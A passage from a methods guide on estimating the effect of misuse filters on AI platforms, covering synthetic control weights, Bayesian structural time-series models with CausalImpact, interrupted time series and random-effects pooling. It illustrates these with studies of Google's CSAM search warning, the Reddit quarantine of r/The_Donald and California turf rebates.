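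Weights are convex if none is negative and they add up to one. Suppose one control platform averaged 50 misuse events per 100,000 conversations in the pre-period and another averaged 30. Weighting each by one half gives 40, which matches Platform A's pre-period average. If the two controls then fall to 41 and 23, the same weights give a counterfactual of 32 for A.

If the only controls had averaged 30 and 20, no convex weighting of them could reach 40. A regression could multiply the control at 30 by 4/3, and if that control then fell to 24, the counterfactual would again be 32. This is extrapolation, because it assumes that A's rate stays in proportion to a series that never came near its level. Brodersen and colleagues chose unrestricted weights so that they could use controls of any scale, even ones that fall when the treated series rises. Abadie prefers convex weights because they rule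 out extrapolation and make a poor match visible.

Convex weights are also easier to debate. Abadie's main example is the effect of German reunification in 1990 on income per head in West Germany. The synthetic control is 42% Austria, 22% United States, 16% Japan, 11% Switzerland and 9% Netherlands, and the other eleven candidate countries get no weight. A critic can object that reunification may have diverted German demand and investment away from Austria. If so, the Austrian figures are too low and the estimated loss is too small. A regression on the same data gives weight to nearly all 16 countries, including −0.09 to Greece, which makes its weights hard to discuss in this way.

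For West Germany, the choice between these kinds of weights made only a moderate difference. Samartsidis and colleagues estimated an average annual loss of $1,322 per head with convex weights, $1,473 with regression and $1,629 with the BSTS method. Difference-in-differences estimated a gain of $604. That method weights the controls equally and assumes that the treated and control series move in parallel, but West German income had been rising faster than the other countries' average for decades.

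### Too many controls for too few weeks

If a regression has as many coefficients as there are weeks in the pre-period, it can reproduce any treated series exactly from random numbers, so its fit does not indicate how well it will forecast. On average, k unrelated controls will seem to explain a share k/(n − 1) of the variation in n weeks of noise. Ten such controls seem to explain about 20% of the variation in 52 weeks. If the developer combines the weeks into 13 four-week blocks, as in the earlier example of Platform E, the same ten controls seem to explain 83%, and twelve seem to explain all of it.

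Convex weights reduce this overfitting but do not prevent it. In the model of shared causes, the analyst wants controls whose average μ matches that of the treated platform. In a short, noisy pre-period, a combination with the wrong μ can fit just as well if the chance variation ε offsets the error, but that offset will not continue after the rollout. Abadie gives a limit on the resulting bias. The limit falls as the pre-period gets longer, rises with noise and the number of controls, and applies only if the controls fit the treated series well in the pre-period. Some published studies are far from meeting these conditions. *ClusterSC* mentions an evaluation of a crime intervention with 3,535 candidate controls and 12 pre-intervention measurements, though that evaluation also used other variables.

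When controls closely resemble one another, very different weights can fit the pre-period equally well, a related problem that *Graph-Regularized Synthetic Control for Stable Counterfactual Estimation under Donor Redundancy* (2026) analyses. Suppose two controls both followed Platform A exactly before the filter, at around 40. If one then stays at 40 and the other drops to 30, any counterfactual from 30 to 40 is consistent with the pre-period. With an observed rate of 26, the filter's effect could be anything from a 13% to a 35% reduction. A method that reports only the best-fitting set of weights does not show this range, and a little noise in the pre-period can determine which set fits best.

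A BSTS averages over many possible sets of controls, so the range around its forecast is wider when those sets give different predictions. In the advertising study, Brodersen and colleagues set the model's prior expectation at about three useful controls. Samartsidis and colleagues warn that the method needs a longer pre-period than synthetic control, because it must also estimate the trend from the same data. They recommend repeating the analysis without the controls that received the largest weights, to see whether the result depends on any one of them.

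*Estimating Causal Effects with Observational Data* (2025), a guide for agricultural economists, recommends a "sufficiently large but not too large" number of controls, which is reasonable but hard to apply. With a year of weekly data for Platform A, three to five controls would be a sensible start, each with a stated reason why it should move with A and why the filter should not affect it. Abadie adds that analysts can choose the controls, calculate convex weights, and even publish both before the post-period begins, so that nobody can suspect them of picking the controls that gave the best result.

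### Google's warning on searches for child abuse material

Google had to find controls of this kind when it changed a warning in its search engine. Since 2013, it has shown a box above the results when someone appears to be searching for child sexual abuse material. From August 2024 to January 2025, the box appeared for about 20 million searches a month, some of them innocent. In most countries, the old version mainly told people how to report such material. The new version emphasises the consequences of looking for it and links to confidential help. *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effect of the change. Umbach and Hunt both work at Google.

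Eleven regions switched on 12 February 2025. The researchers left out the United Kingdom, whose old box already offered help, and South Korea, where Google had found no organisation to provide it. That left Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United States. The controls were Austria, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland, which had no box before or after. The researchers also selected Iceland and Luxembourg but dropped them because these countries had fewer than 100 relevant sessions a day.

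The outcome was the share of sessions in which someone who had made one such search made another. Umbach and colleagues used difference-in-differences and found that the new box lowered this share by 3.8 percentage points (95% interval 2.6 to 5.0). All nine treated countries already had the old box, so this is the effect of replacing one warning with another. Converting it into a log rate ratio requires knowing what the share would have been with the old box. A fall of 3.8 points is a 19% reduction from a share of 20%, but only a 9.5% reduction from a share of 40%.

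When the researchers kept only the European treated countries, the estimate rose to 5.6 points (4.3 to 6.9). The five control countries stayed the same, so only the treated group changed. European countries made up just under half of the treated sessions, so if every session counts equally, the two results imply a fall of only about 2 points in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The new box may have worked better in Europe, or the controls may match the other four countries less well.

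Umbach and colleagues chose control countries where over 93% of people use the internet, Google handles over 80% of searches, the law is similar, and anonymous help is available. These are good reasons to think people in the two groups have similar opportunities to search and similar reasons to stop. But the method requires the share of repeat searches to move in parallel from week to week, and these criteria don't establish that it would.

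Only the pre-period can provide evidence that the controls are well matched, and it lasted just 26 days. Google deletes detailed records of sensitive searches after 90 days, and the researchers did not agree on the control countries until 17 April, so their data start on 17 January. If they had agreed by launch day, they could have had 90 days of data from before the change. A developer can avoid this problem by choosing controls before the rollout and saving weekly totals, which don't require keeping anyone's individual searches.

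A test for different trends in those 26 days found no clear difference between the treated and control countries (p = 0.33). With only three complete weeks of data, the test could easily miss a gradual divergence, so passing it is weak evidence that the trends matched. Umbach and colleagues say that more weeks would have given more confidence.

The researchers also tried a comparison within countries, using languages in which the new box did not appear, such as Spanish in the United States and English in Germany. They abandoned it because the trends already differed before the change (p < 0.05). People in the same country share its news, laws and police, which might be expected to make them better controls, but those who search in a minority language may differ from their neighbours in ways that matter more than where they live. The main result therefore has no support from a second, independent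 set of controls.

News events then affected the data from the control countries. On 21 March, in the sixth week after the launch, Danish police arrested a former politician over child abuse material. In Austria, police acted against a gang who called themselves "pedo-hunters" and attacked gay men. Four of the five fastest-rising searches in Denmark that week concerned the Danish case. Umbach and colleagues think curious people made a single search that Google classified as seeking abuse material and then stopped. This would lower the share of repeat searches in the control countries and make the new box look less effective.

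Suppose each of the five control countries has 100 relevant sessions a week, 30 of them with a repeat search. If the news adds 100 single-search sessions in Denmark, the combined share of sessions with a repeat search falls from 150 in 500 to 150 in 600, or from 30% to 25%. This drop is larger than the estimated effect of the new box. Matching cannot prevent it because the news came after the pre-period. The analyst can repeat the analysis without Denmark and Austria, or without the affected weeks.

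The best controls might have been the ten other countries with the old box, including Brazil, India, Italy and Spain. But Google changed the box in those countries on 24 February, only 12 days after the first group, and the fall in repeat searches did not become statistically significant until about two weeks after the first launch. The second change was smaller, affecting wording and links for victims and for reporting. The researchers wanted to evaluate it separately but found no suitable comparison group. Delaying the second change by a few months would have given Google controls for the first group and a longer pre-period for the second.

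Locations in the data can also be wrong. Someone in Norway who connects through a server in the United States sees the American box and counts as American. Umbach and colleagues expect such errors to make their estimate too small, if they affect it at all. The records don't show whether people gave up or went to another search engine.

Five helplines shared their daily website traffic. For each one, the researchers fitted trends before and after the launch and estimated the jump in traffic at the launch.

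| Country | Traffic counted | Jump in visits per day | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | From the box | 6.0 | 0.9 |
| Canada | All visits | 6.2 | 1.6 |
| Germany | From Google | 57.9 | 25.8 |
| Ireland | From the box | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| United Kingdom | From the box | 33.4 | 5.0 |

All five jumps are statistically significant, and they come from records that Google does not keep. They are evidence that people used the links, but not that they searched less. None of these series has a control. This matters little where the helpline counted only visits from the box, because little else could have caused a sudden jump in those visits. But the Canadian and German figures could include the effects of other publicity, and Umbach and colleagues suspect that social media campaigns affected some of the data. The size of the German jump is uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 7 to 108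 visits a day. The jump may also have been brief. The estimated trend afterward was lower by 1.7 daily visits per day, which would cancel the gain in about five weeks, though this change in trend was not statistically significant.

A French service supplied weekly totals instead. It averaged 70 visitors a week in the first six weeks of 2025 and 179 from week 8 to week 20. But its traffic had already tripled before the new box appeared, from 32 visitors in week 1 to 96 in week 5. Without a control series, we cannot tell how much of the later increase would have happened anyway.

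## The Bayesian structural time-series model, step by step

After shortlisting control series, the analyst uses them to forecast Platform A's misuse rate and estimate how far off that forecast might be. A Bayesian structural time-series model treats the misuse rate as a sum of unobserved parts. The analyst estimates these parts from the pre-period and projects their sum into the post-period.

### The equations

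Brodersen and colleagues build the model from an observation equation, which adds up the parts to give the recorded rate, and state equations, which describe how the parts change from week to week. For weekly data, the observation equation is

yₜ = μₜ + γₜ + Σⱼ βⱼxⱼₜ + εₜ

and the state equations are

μₜ₊₁ = μₜ + δₜ + ηₜ

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + ζₜ

γₜ₊₁ = −(γₜ + γₜ₋₁ + … + γₜ₋ₛ₊₂) + ωₜ

| Symbol | Meaning |
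|---|---|
| yₜ | Platform A's misuse rate in week t |
| μₜ | Level: the part of the rate that neither the season nor the controls explain |
| δₜ | Slope: the expected change in the level by next week |
| γₜ | Seasonal effect, in a cycle of s seasons |
| xⱼₜ, βⱼ | Rate on control j in week t, and its coefficient |
| εₜ | Noise that affects one week only |
| ηₜ, ζₜ, ωₜ | Random changes in the level, slope and seasonal pattern |

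All the random terms follow normal distributions with mean zero, but their effects last for different lengths of time. ε covers temporary changes, such as a jump in the rate when one persistent user has a busy week, while η covers lasting shifts in the level, such as when someone publishes a jailbreak that stays in use.

The version without a slope is the local level model, and the version with one is the local linear trend. The choice matters most in long forecasts. Suppose the level changes by a random amount each week, with a standard deviation of 1 per 100,000. These changes alone give a forecast 12 weeks ahead a standard deviation of √12, or 3.5, and a forecast a year ahead a standard deviation of 7.2. If the slope also changes, with a standard deviation of 0.2 a week, these figures rise to 5.7 and 43, and the year-ahead figure is then larger than Platform A's whole misuse rate. Brodersen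 and colleagues warn that the local linear trend often gives implausibly wide ranges over long periods, and they offer a compromise in which the slope keeps returning to a long-run average. When Samartsidis and colleagues applied the model to West Germany, they dropped the slope because it widened the intervals substantially without improving the fit.

The seasonal equation makes the effects of a full cycle add up to roughly zero. With daily data and s = 7, Sunday's effect is minus the sum of the other six days' effects, plus a small random change. Weekly data can only show an annual cycle, and one year of pre-period data isn't enough to separate that cycle from a trend. If school holidays affect every platform alike, the control series can account for them instead.

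### Averaging over sets of controls

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution for each unknown before the data come in, and uses the data to update it to a posterior. For the coefficients β, Brodersen and colleagues use a spike-and-slab prior. The spike is the probability that a control's coefficient is exactly zero. The slab is a wide normal distribution, centred on zero, for the coefficient if it is not zero. The analyst sets the spike by guessing how many controls will be useful. A guess of three out of ten gives each control a 30% prior chance of a nonzero coefficient.

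Ten candidate control series form 1,024 possible sets. A set's posterior probability rises with how well it fits the pre-period and falls with the number of coefficients it uses. The forecast is an average over the sets, weighted by these probabilities. Suppose only two sets have meaningful probability for Platform A. One has a probability of 60% and forecasts an average rate of 31 per 100,000, the other has 40% and forecasts 33.5, and each forecast has a standard deviation of 3. The combined forecast is 0.6 × 31 + 0.4 × 33.5 = 32. Its variance is 9 from the individual forecasts plus 1.5 from the difference between them, which gives a standard deviation of 3.2. An analyst who kept only the more probable set would report 31 with a standard deviation of 3.

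The coefficients in this version stay fixed over time. Brodersen and colleagues also describe a version in which each coefficient follows its own random walk, for cases where the relation between the platforms changes.

### From the pre-period to a log rate ratio

Fitting the model to the logarithms of the rates makes sense for Platform A, because a shared cause tends to change platforms' rates by similar percentages. If the controls' coefficients add up to one and all the controls fall by 20%, the forecast also falls by 20%, from 40 to 32. If the coefficients add up to 0.8, because the prior pulls them toward zero or because the controls are noisy, the forecast falls only to 33.5. The filter then appears to have cut misuse by 22% instead of 19%.

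The analysis has four steps.

1. **Fit the model to the pre-period.** A computer alternates between drawing a plausible path for the level and seasons, given the coefficients and variances, and drawing plausible coefficients and variances, given that path. Each round yields one complete set of values, called a draw.

2. **Simulate the post-period.** For each draw, the computer carries the level forward with fresh random changes, adds the coefficients times the rates that the controls actually recorded after the rollout, and adds weekly noise. The result is one possible course of Platform A's misuse without the filter. Platform A's own post-period rates play no part in this.

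3. **Subtract.** The observed rate minus the simulated rate gives a possible effect for each week.

4. **Summarise.** The spread of the draws in a given week gives the pointwise effect and its interval. Averaging or adding up the weeks within each draw gives the average and cumulative effects.

The order in step 4 matters because errors in neighbouring weeks are correlated. If the level has drifted up by week 3, it is probably still high in week 4. When the level's weekly changes have a standard deviation of 1 per 100,000, the error in a 12-week average has a standard deviation of 2.1. Treating the 12 pointwise errors as independent would underestimate this as 0.74.

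Pointwise effects can show whether a filter loses its grip as people find ways around it. The cumulative effect makes sense for counts, but not for rates. The analyst should therefore multiply each week's simulated rate by that week's number of conversations and add up the events. For draw d, this gives the number of events E⁽ᵈ⁾ expected without the filter. If O is the number that occurred, the log rate ratio for that draw is

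θ⁽ᵈ⁾ = ln( O / E⁽ᵈ⁾ )

Here are five draws for Platform A, which had 10 million conversations and 2,600 misuse events in a post-period of 12 weeks.

| Rate without the filter | Average effect | Cumulative effect | Log rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | −2 | −200 | −0.07 |
| 30 | −4 | −400 | −0.14 |
| 32 | −6 | −600 | −0.21 |
| 34 | −8 | −800 | −0.27 |
| 36 | −10 | −1,000 | −0.33 |

The mean of the last column is the estimate, and its standard deviation is the standard error. These five draws give −0.20 and 0.10, but a real analysis needs at least a thousand. If a thousand draws gave −0.21 and 0.10, the 95% interval would run from about −0.41 to −0.01, which would mean the filter prevented between 1% and 33% of the misuse. The next stage, pooling, needs only each platform's estimate and standard error.

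Published results often omit the draws, but an analyst can approximate the standard error from the 95% interval around the forecast. The analyst subtracts the logarithm of the lower limit from the logarithm of the upper limit and divides the difference by 3.92, the width of a 95% interval in standard errors.

Google's free package CausalImpact carries out these steps with a single command. By default it fits a local level and fixed coefficients, with no slope or seasons. It fits them to the rates themselves, so the analyst has to take logarithms beforehand. It also prints a tail-area probability that is easy to misread. According to the reference manual, Google's *Inferring causal impact using structural time-series models*, this is a one-sided test, while checking whether the interval includes zero is a two-sided test. A result can therefore have p = 0.04 and a 95% interval that includes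 zero.

### Simulated data and an advertising campaign

Brodersen and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with known effects. Each series ran daily from January 2013 to June 2014, with an intervention on 1 January 2014. It was the sum of daily noise, a drifting level and two smooth waves that served as controls. The controls' coefficients started at 1 and drifted with a standard deviation of 0.01 a day. To add an effect, they multiplied the values from the intervention onward by one plus the effect size. They generated 256 series for each effect size and counted an effect as detected if the 95% interval for the cumulative effect excluded zero.

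The method missed effects of 1% about 90% of the time and detected effects of 25% most of the time. When the true effect was 10%, the pointwise intervals contained it about 95% of the time throughout the six months, widening as the estimates grew less accurate. These results are a best case, because the fitted model had the same structure as the process that generated the data.

The researchers also tested what happens when the drift in the coefficients triples to 0.03 a day, starting 90 days after the intervention. (Brodersen and colleagues describe this as a change in the coefficients in the paper's text, but as a change in the level in a caption.) By the end of six months, a coefficient would typically have moved by about 0.3 since the intervention, instead of 0.13, and the estimates became much less reliable. The pre-period gave no sign of this change. A new model release that alters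 how people misuse one platform but not another could likewise make the estimates for Platform A less reliable.

The researchers' real example is the six-week advertising campaign from the discussion of outside series. They counted all clicks through to the advertiser's website, both paid and free, because paid clicks partly replace free ones. They then added up the clicks from the 95 treated market areas and analysed the total as a single series.

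| Analysis | Extra clicks | Increase (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| BSTS with untreated areas as controls | 88,400 | 22% (13% to 30%) |
| BSTS with search volumes as controls | 85,900 | 21% (12% to 30%) |
| Conventional analysis of the experiment | 84,700 | (19% to 22%) |

When applied to the untreated areas, with search volumes as controls, the method estimated an increase of 2%, with an interval from −6% to 10%. The observed and forecast series also converged again about a week after the campaign ended, which would be unlikely if the forecast had drifted.

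Brodersen and colleagues go too far in concluding that their method effectively removed the need for the randomised experiment. The BSTS intervals are more than five times as wide as the experiment's. An effect of 5% would probably have been clear in the experiment, but the BSTS interval would have included zero. The treated areas had also been chosen at random, a protection that is missing when a developer introduces a mitigation in response to a jump in misuse.

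### How the model fails

Leaving out a trend that exists makes the intervals too narrow. *Estimating the effectiveness of permanent price reductions for competing products* (2020) compared two versions of a related model on simulated sales. With a trend component, the intervals widened as the forecast got longer and contained the true value 95% of the time, while without one they stayed the same width and contained it 82% to 89% of the time.

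Besides widening the intervals, a flexible trend can absorb an effect that starts before the official rollout date. Suppose the developer tries the filter on a growing share of Platform A's users during the last eight weeks of the pre-period, and the rate drops by 0.5 a week as a result. The level is then 4 too low when the forecast begins, so the counterfactual is near 28 instead of 32. If the model also extends the slope over the next 12 weeks, the average counterfactual falls by another 3.25, to about 25. With an observed rate of 26, the filter would seem to have raised misuse slightly. Ending the pre-period before the trial avoids this problem. A slow effect that begins after the rollout date doesn't cause it, because the model doesn't use Platform A's rates from then on.

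**Fixed coefficients** can bias the estimate if a platform's relationship to its controls changes. Suppose Platform A's misuse rate was always 80% of a control's, at 40 and 50, and the control then falls to 40. The model forecasts 32 for A. But suppose A has also gained more harmless users, so that without the filter its rate would have been only 70% of the control's, or 28. If the observed rate is 26, the filter reduced misuse by 7%, but the model estimates 19%. If the pre-period already shows some drift, letting the coefficients drift gives a wider interval that better reflects the uncertainty. But *An R package for causal inference using Bayesian structural time-series models*, the guide to CausalImpact, warns that combining drifting coefficients with a drifting level often makes the model too flexible. In the package's source code, *impact model* (Brodersen, 2014), this option also gives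 every control a coefficient instead of selecting among them.

**The prior on the level.** The analyst has to supply a first guess of how much the level changes from one period to the next. CausalImpact's default is 0.01 standard deviations of the data. The guide describes this as typical for stable series, such as large volumes of web searches, and recommends 0.1 as a safer choice when in doubt. That recommendation applies to misuse rates. If Platform A's weekly rates have a standard deviation of 5 per 100,000, the default implies that the level typically moves by only 0.17 per 100,000 over 12 weeks, while the safer setting implies 1.7.

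*Multilevel non-linear interrupted time series analysis* (2025) ran CausalImpact on 3,000 simulated datasets as a comparison for its own method. With the default guess, the package found an overall effect in 73% of the datasets that had none, and its 95% intervals for the overall effect contained the true value only 19% to 27% of the time. Setting the guess from each series' pre-period raised coverage to between 79% and 86%, which is still too low. The 2015 simulations had good coverage with a guess of 0.1, so they are no evidence for the default.

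A bad prior guess about how much the level moves may persist even with more data, because the source code gives this prior the weight of 32 observations. The prior supplies at least 38% of the information about that movement with 52 weeks of data, and at least 71% with 13 four-week blocks.

The source code also sets a default prior that the controls will explain 80% of the variation in the treated series, and gives this prior the weight of 50 observations. This suits advertising clicks, but if the controls explain only 20% of the variation in a platform's misuse over 52 weeks, the estimated standard deviation of the weekly noise will be about a fifth too small. An analyst can avoid these defaults by building the model in bsts, the package CausalImpact depends on, and passing it to CausalImpact.

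Coverage can also depend on the length of the pre-period. In simulations based on a monthly series with a short pre-period, *Let Time Tell* (2026) found that CausalImpact's coverage fell below the stated 95% at intermediate lengths and recovered at longer ones. Adding a few months of data therefore may not improve coverage.

**Rare counts.** The model assumes normally distributed noise, which can take any value. Platform E averages two misuse events a week. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance puts 8% of its probability below zero, where no count can be, and draws below zero have no logarithm. Modelling the logarithm of the rate works for Platform A, with over 200 events a week, but not for Platform E, where many weeks are empty. A count model handles both:

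events in week t ~ Poisson( nₜ · exp(μₜ + γₜ + Σⱼ βⱼxⱼₜ) )

Here nₜ is the number of conversations, and the controls enter as logarithms of their rates. The terms inside the brackets evolve as before, but the forecast can't go below zero, and the model allows for weeks with no events. A few people cause many of the events, so a negative binomial distribution, which allows more variation than a Poisson, will usually suit misuse counts better.

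### What the interval covers

Assuming the model is right, the interval around Platform A's effect accounts for forecast uncertainty about which controls matter, what their coefficients are, how far the level will drift, and how noisy each week will be.

CausalImpact includes weekly noise in the effect's interval, while CausalPy, another free package, leaves it out. If the weekly noise has a standard deviation of 5 per 100,000, leaving it out lowers the standard error of Platform A's 12-week log rate ratio only from 0.10 to 0.09. For a single week, it would roughly halve the forecast's standard deviation. An analyst who combines estimates from both packages should first make sure they treat weekly noise the same way.

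The interval does not account for bias from bad controls or other violated assumptions. If some people blocked on Platform A move to the control platforms and raise the rates there by 5%, the counterfactual becomes 33.6 and the estimated reduction grows from 19% to 23%, while the standard error stays at 0.10. A longer pre-period would narrow the interval but would not remove this bias.

For the same reason, CausalImpact's "posterior probability of an effect", which would be about 98% for Platform A, is only the probability that misuse fell below the forecast by more than the model's own errors can explain. It is not the probability that the mitigation worked, because a change in the detector on the rollout date could produce the same figure.

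### Interrupted time series

A simpler rival, interrupted time series analysis (ITS), fits straight lines to the treated series before and after the intervention:

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁T + β₂D + β₃P + εₜ

T is the time since the start of the data. D is 0 before the intervention and 1 after it. P is 0 before the intervention and the time since it afterward. β₁ is the slope before the intervention, β₂ is the immediate jump, and β₃ is the change in slope. Estimating β₂ and β₃ separately distinguishes a sudden effect from a gradual one, and anyone can check the result on a graph.

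Interrupted time series (ITS) analysis estimates the counterfactual by extending the pre-filter trend line. If Platform A's rate was flat at 40 before the filter, ITS gives the same 35% reduction as a before-and-after comparison, because it uses no control series. The basic version also treats errors as independent from week to week. Its 95% interval doesn't widen when the true course departs from a straight line, and in the simulations in *Let Time Tell* it contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. Brodersen and colleagues point out that ordinary regression is a special case of their model in which the level and coefficients stay constant.

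### The quarantine and restriction of r/The_Donald

*Make Reddit Great Again* (Trujillo and Cresci, 2022) used both methods on r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump. Reddit quarantined the forum on 26 June 2019 after repeated reports that it incited violence. The quarantine removed it from search results and non-subscribers' feeds, and showed visitors a warning. On 26 February 2020, Reddit removed several moderators and let only approved users start new threads. Activity stopped within weeks, and Reddit banned the forum on 29 June.

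The researchers collected over 15 million posts, covering 30 weeks on each side of the quarantine and of the restriction. They paid special attention to 2,239 "core users", who had posted in the forum in every one of the 30 weeks before the quarantine. These were about 1% of the users and wrote 54% of the comments. To measure toxicity, they scored comments with Perspective, an automated service from Google, and called a comment severely toxic if it scored at least 0.5 out of 1.

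The quarantine reduced comments in the forum by an estimated 10.7% (95% interval 5.5% to 16%) and new threads by 8.5% (0.6% to 17%). The forum averaged 25,457 comments a day against a forecast of 28,501 (interval 27,019 to 29,879). For the next stage, this converts to a log rate ratio of −0.11 with a standard error of 0.026. The BSTS estimates for core users were as follows.

| Core users | Quarantine, inside the forum | Quarantine, elsewhere on Reddit | Restriction, elsewhere on Reddit |
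|---|---|---|---|
| Comments per day | −27% (−32 to −21) | −18% (−21 to −15) | −7% (−14 to +1) |
| New threads per day | −14% (−21 to −6) | −1% (−5 to +4) | −33% (−39 to −28) |
| Users commenting per day | −23% (−25 to −21) | −15% (−16 to −12) | −21% (−26 to −15) |
| Share of comments severely toxic | −6.4% (−8.2 to −4.8) | −2.1% (−4.3 to −0.1) | +3.3% (+1.3 to +5.7) |
| Median toxicity score | −6.0% (−7.9 to −4.0) | −0.7% (−2.0 to +0.5) | +3.9% (+2.5 to +5.6) |

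Trujillo and Cresci conclude that both interventions reduced activity but increased toxicity. For the quarantine, the evidence of increased toxicity comes from the ITS lines, since none of the BSTS estimates shows an increase. The ITS lines show toxicity inside the forum dropping at once and then climbing. After about six months, the share of severely toxic comments was higher than before the quarantine. The BSTS estimate averages the drop and the climb over 30 weeks, which gives a modest fall, so an analyst should always look at the pointwise effects as well.

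It is less clear that the quarantine caused the climb. Toxicity was already rising before June 2019, and the House of Representatives impeached Trump in December, within the post-period. A comparison with other political forums might have separated these causes, but the study has no control series. Trujillo and Cresci argue that an independent forum would be hard to find because Reddit users take part in many forums. Their concern is reasonable, but without a control series the BSTS has no regression term. CausalImpact's default model then carries the last estimated level forward, which amounts to a before-and-after comparison that allows for drift.

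The way the researchers selected core users also exaggerates the decline in their comments. Core users had, by definition, posted every week for 30 weeks, and some would have lost interest in the next 30 weeks whatever Reddit did. Their comments fell by 27%, compared with 10.7% for everyone, and part of that drop is due to the selection rule. The researchers could have estimated how much by applying the same rule to users of another forum.

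A different problem with the estimate of the restriction's effect on toxicity is that protests over the police killing of George Floyd began on 26 May 2020, three months into the post-period, and toxicity surged. When Trujillo and Cresci shortened the analysis to 12 weeks on each side to exclude the protests, the share of severely toxic comments was still up by 3.5% (0.8% to 6.1%), but the median score changed by only −0.1% (−1.7% to +1.4%). They describe their conclusions as robust to the protests, but only the result for severely toxic comments supports that.

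The number of severely toxic comments may not have risen even where their share did. After the restriction, core users wrote about 7% fewer comments elsewhere on Reddit, and the share that was severely toxic was 3% larger. Multiplying volume by share gives around 3% to 4% fewer severely toxic comments. The same calculation gives a drop of about 32% inside the quarantined forum. But neither figure includes what people wrote after leaving Reddit, and many members moved to a separate website.

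The BSTS is also less vulnerable than basic ITS to the correlation between neighbouring days in these data. The activity series had Durbin–Watson statistics between 0.58 and 1.54, where 2 would mean no correlation. If each day's error depends only on the previous day's, these values imply that assuming independence would understate the standard error of an average by a factor of 1.3 to 2.4.

*Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?* (Russo, Styzcen and colleagues, 2025) shows that Reddit forums can serve as control series. The researchers studied r/exredpill, a forum for people leaving misogynist online movements, and used 48 other forums as controls. After Reddit banned r/Braincels, one of the movements' forums, activity on r/exredpill rose by an estimated 88%. But the researchers chose controls whose users resembled those of the banned and quarantined forums in age,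 sex and politics. That resemblance is weak evidence that the controls' activity would rise and fall with activity on r/exredpill, which was the series they had to forecast.

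## Pooling the platform estimates

A developer with a filter on five platforms ends the first stage with five log rate ratios and five standard errors. In the second stage, the developer combines them into an average and looks for reasons the filter worked better on some platforms than on others. Schmitt and colleagues used the two stages together to estimate how much water Californians saved by removing their lawns.

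### Lawns and water bills in California

Between July 2014 and April 2016, Southern California's regional water wholesaler paid $270.7 million in rebates to people who removed turf. Schmitt and colleagues obtained monthly water bills from three local utilities. They kept 545 households that had taken a rebate and had at least 24 months of bills before removing the turf and 12 months after.

1. **Matching.** For each household, they drew up to 500 candidates from the same zip code that had not taken part. They ranked the candidates by correlation and by time-warped distance, gave the two rankings weights of 0.3 and 0.7, and used the best six as controls.

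2. **Forecasting.** They fitted a BSTS model with a local linear trend and fixed coefficients to each household, then subtracted the forecast from actual use. Dividing by the area of turf removed gave the change in gallons per square foot for each month. This produced 10,759 monthly estimates, about 20 per household.

3. **Meta-regression.** They regressed all the monthly estimates on household characteristics, weather and season, and gave precise estimates more weight. Each household also had its own random intercept, which allows some households to save more than others for reasons the data don't contain.

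Two households in the paper show what the controls contribute. One apparently stopped watering outdoors and used 66% less water than forecast. The other also used less than before, but its six controls did too, so its estimated saving was close to zero. Schmitt and colleagues suggest that drought awareness and the mandatory restrictions of April 2015 led the whole neighbourhood to cut back.

On average, households saved 24.6 gallons a year for each square foot of turf removed. Monthly savings ranged from about 1.5 gallons per square foot in winter to 2.7 in late summer, which is plausible because lawns need more water in summer.

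The reported standard error of 0.11 gallons is much too small. Schmitt and colleagues calculated it by drawing 10,000 estimates at random from the full collection, which treats them as independent. But if a household's forecast is too high in June, it is probably too high in July as well. If the errors within each household were perfectly correlated, there would be only 545 independent estimates, and the standard error would be about 0.47. The margin on the paper's cost for the saved water, $1,422 per acre-foot, would then be closer to $30 than the reported $7.

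Even the 0.47 figure is valid only if households' forecast errors are independent. People who apply for a lawn rebate may care more about drought than their neighbours do. If so, they would have cut their water use more than their controls did in 2015 even if they had kept their lawns, and all 545 forecasts would be too high.

Schmitt and colleagues had hundreds of households, each with erratic water use, and could estimate 11 coefficients besides the intercept. A developer may have only five platforms, which makes that impossible, although a large platform can give a fairly precise estimate by itself. The households also had separate sets of controls and removed their lawns on different dates. Errors in the platform estimates are more likely to go in the same direction, because a developer's platforms run the same model, send their conversations to the same detector, and often have to share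 the same few controls.

### The random-effects model

The simplest model of the second stage has no platform characteristics:

θ̂ᵢ = θ₀ + uᵢ + eᵢ

Here θ̂ᵢ is the estimated log rate ratio on platform i, and θ₀ is the average true effect. The term uᵢ is platform i's true effect minus that average, and its variance is τ². The term eᵢ is the error from the first stage, with standard error sᵢ. This is a random-effects model because it treats the true effects as draws from a distribution, usually a normal one.

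Suppose the first stage gave the estimates below. Better controls have reduced Platform A's standard error from 0.10 to 0.08. The example also assumes that Platform E has grown to 250,000 conversations a week, because 12 weeks of data from a platform with two misuse events a week could not give a standard error of 0.12.

| Platform | Log rate ratio | Change in misuse | Standard error | Weight if τ² = 0 | Random-effects weight |
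|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.21 | −19% | 0.08 | 24% | 25% |
| B | −0.05 | −5% | 0.10 | 15% | 18% |
| C | −0.40 | −33% | 0.15 | 7% | 10% |
| D | −0.12 | −11% | 0.06 | 43% | 33% |
| E | −0.30 | −26% | 0.12 | 11% | 14% |

The most common way to estimate τ² is the DerSimonian–Laird method. It starts by weighting each platform by wᵢ = 1/sᵢ², which gives an average of −0.169. It then measures how far the estimates lie from that average:

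Q = Σ wᵢ(θ̂ᵢ + 0.169)² = 5.91

If all five true effects were the same, Q would average 4, one less than the number of platforms. The excess of 1.91 is the evidence of heterogeneity. Dividing it by Σwᵢ − Σwᵢ²/Σwᵢ, which is 465, converts it into a variance:

τ² = 1.91 / 465 = 0.0041

The square root, τ, is 0.064, so a typical platform's true effect differs from the average by about 6%. If Q had been below 4, the estimate of τ² would have been zero.

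I² expresses the same excess as a share of Q, here 1.91/5.91, or 32%. It estimates how much of the variation between the estimates comes from real differences in effect rather than first-stage error. I² also rises when the estimates are more precise, so a high value doesn't necessarily mean that the effects differ by much. τ is the better measure of how much they differ.

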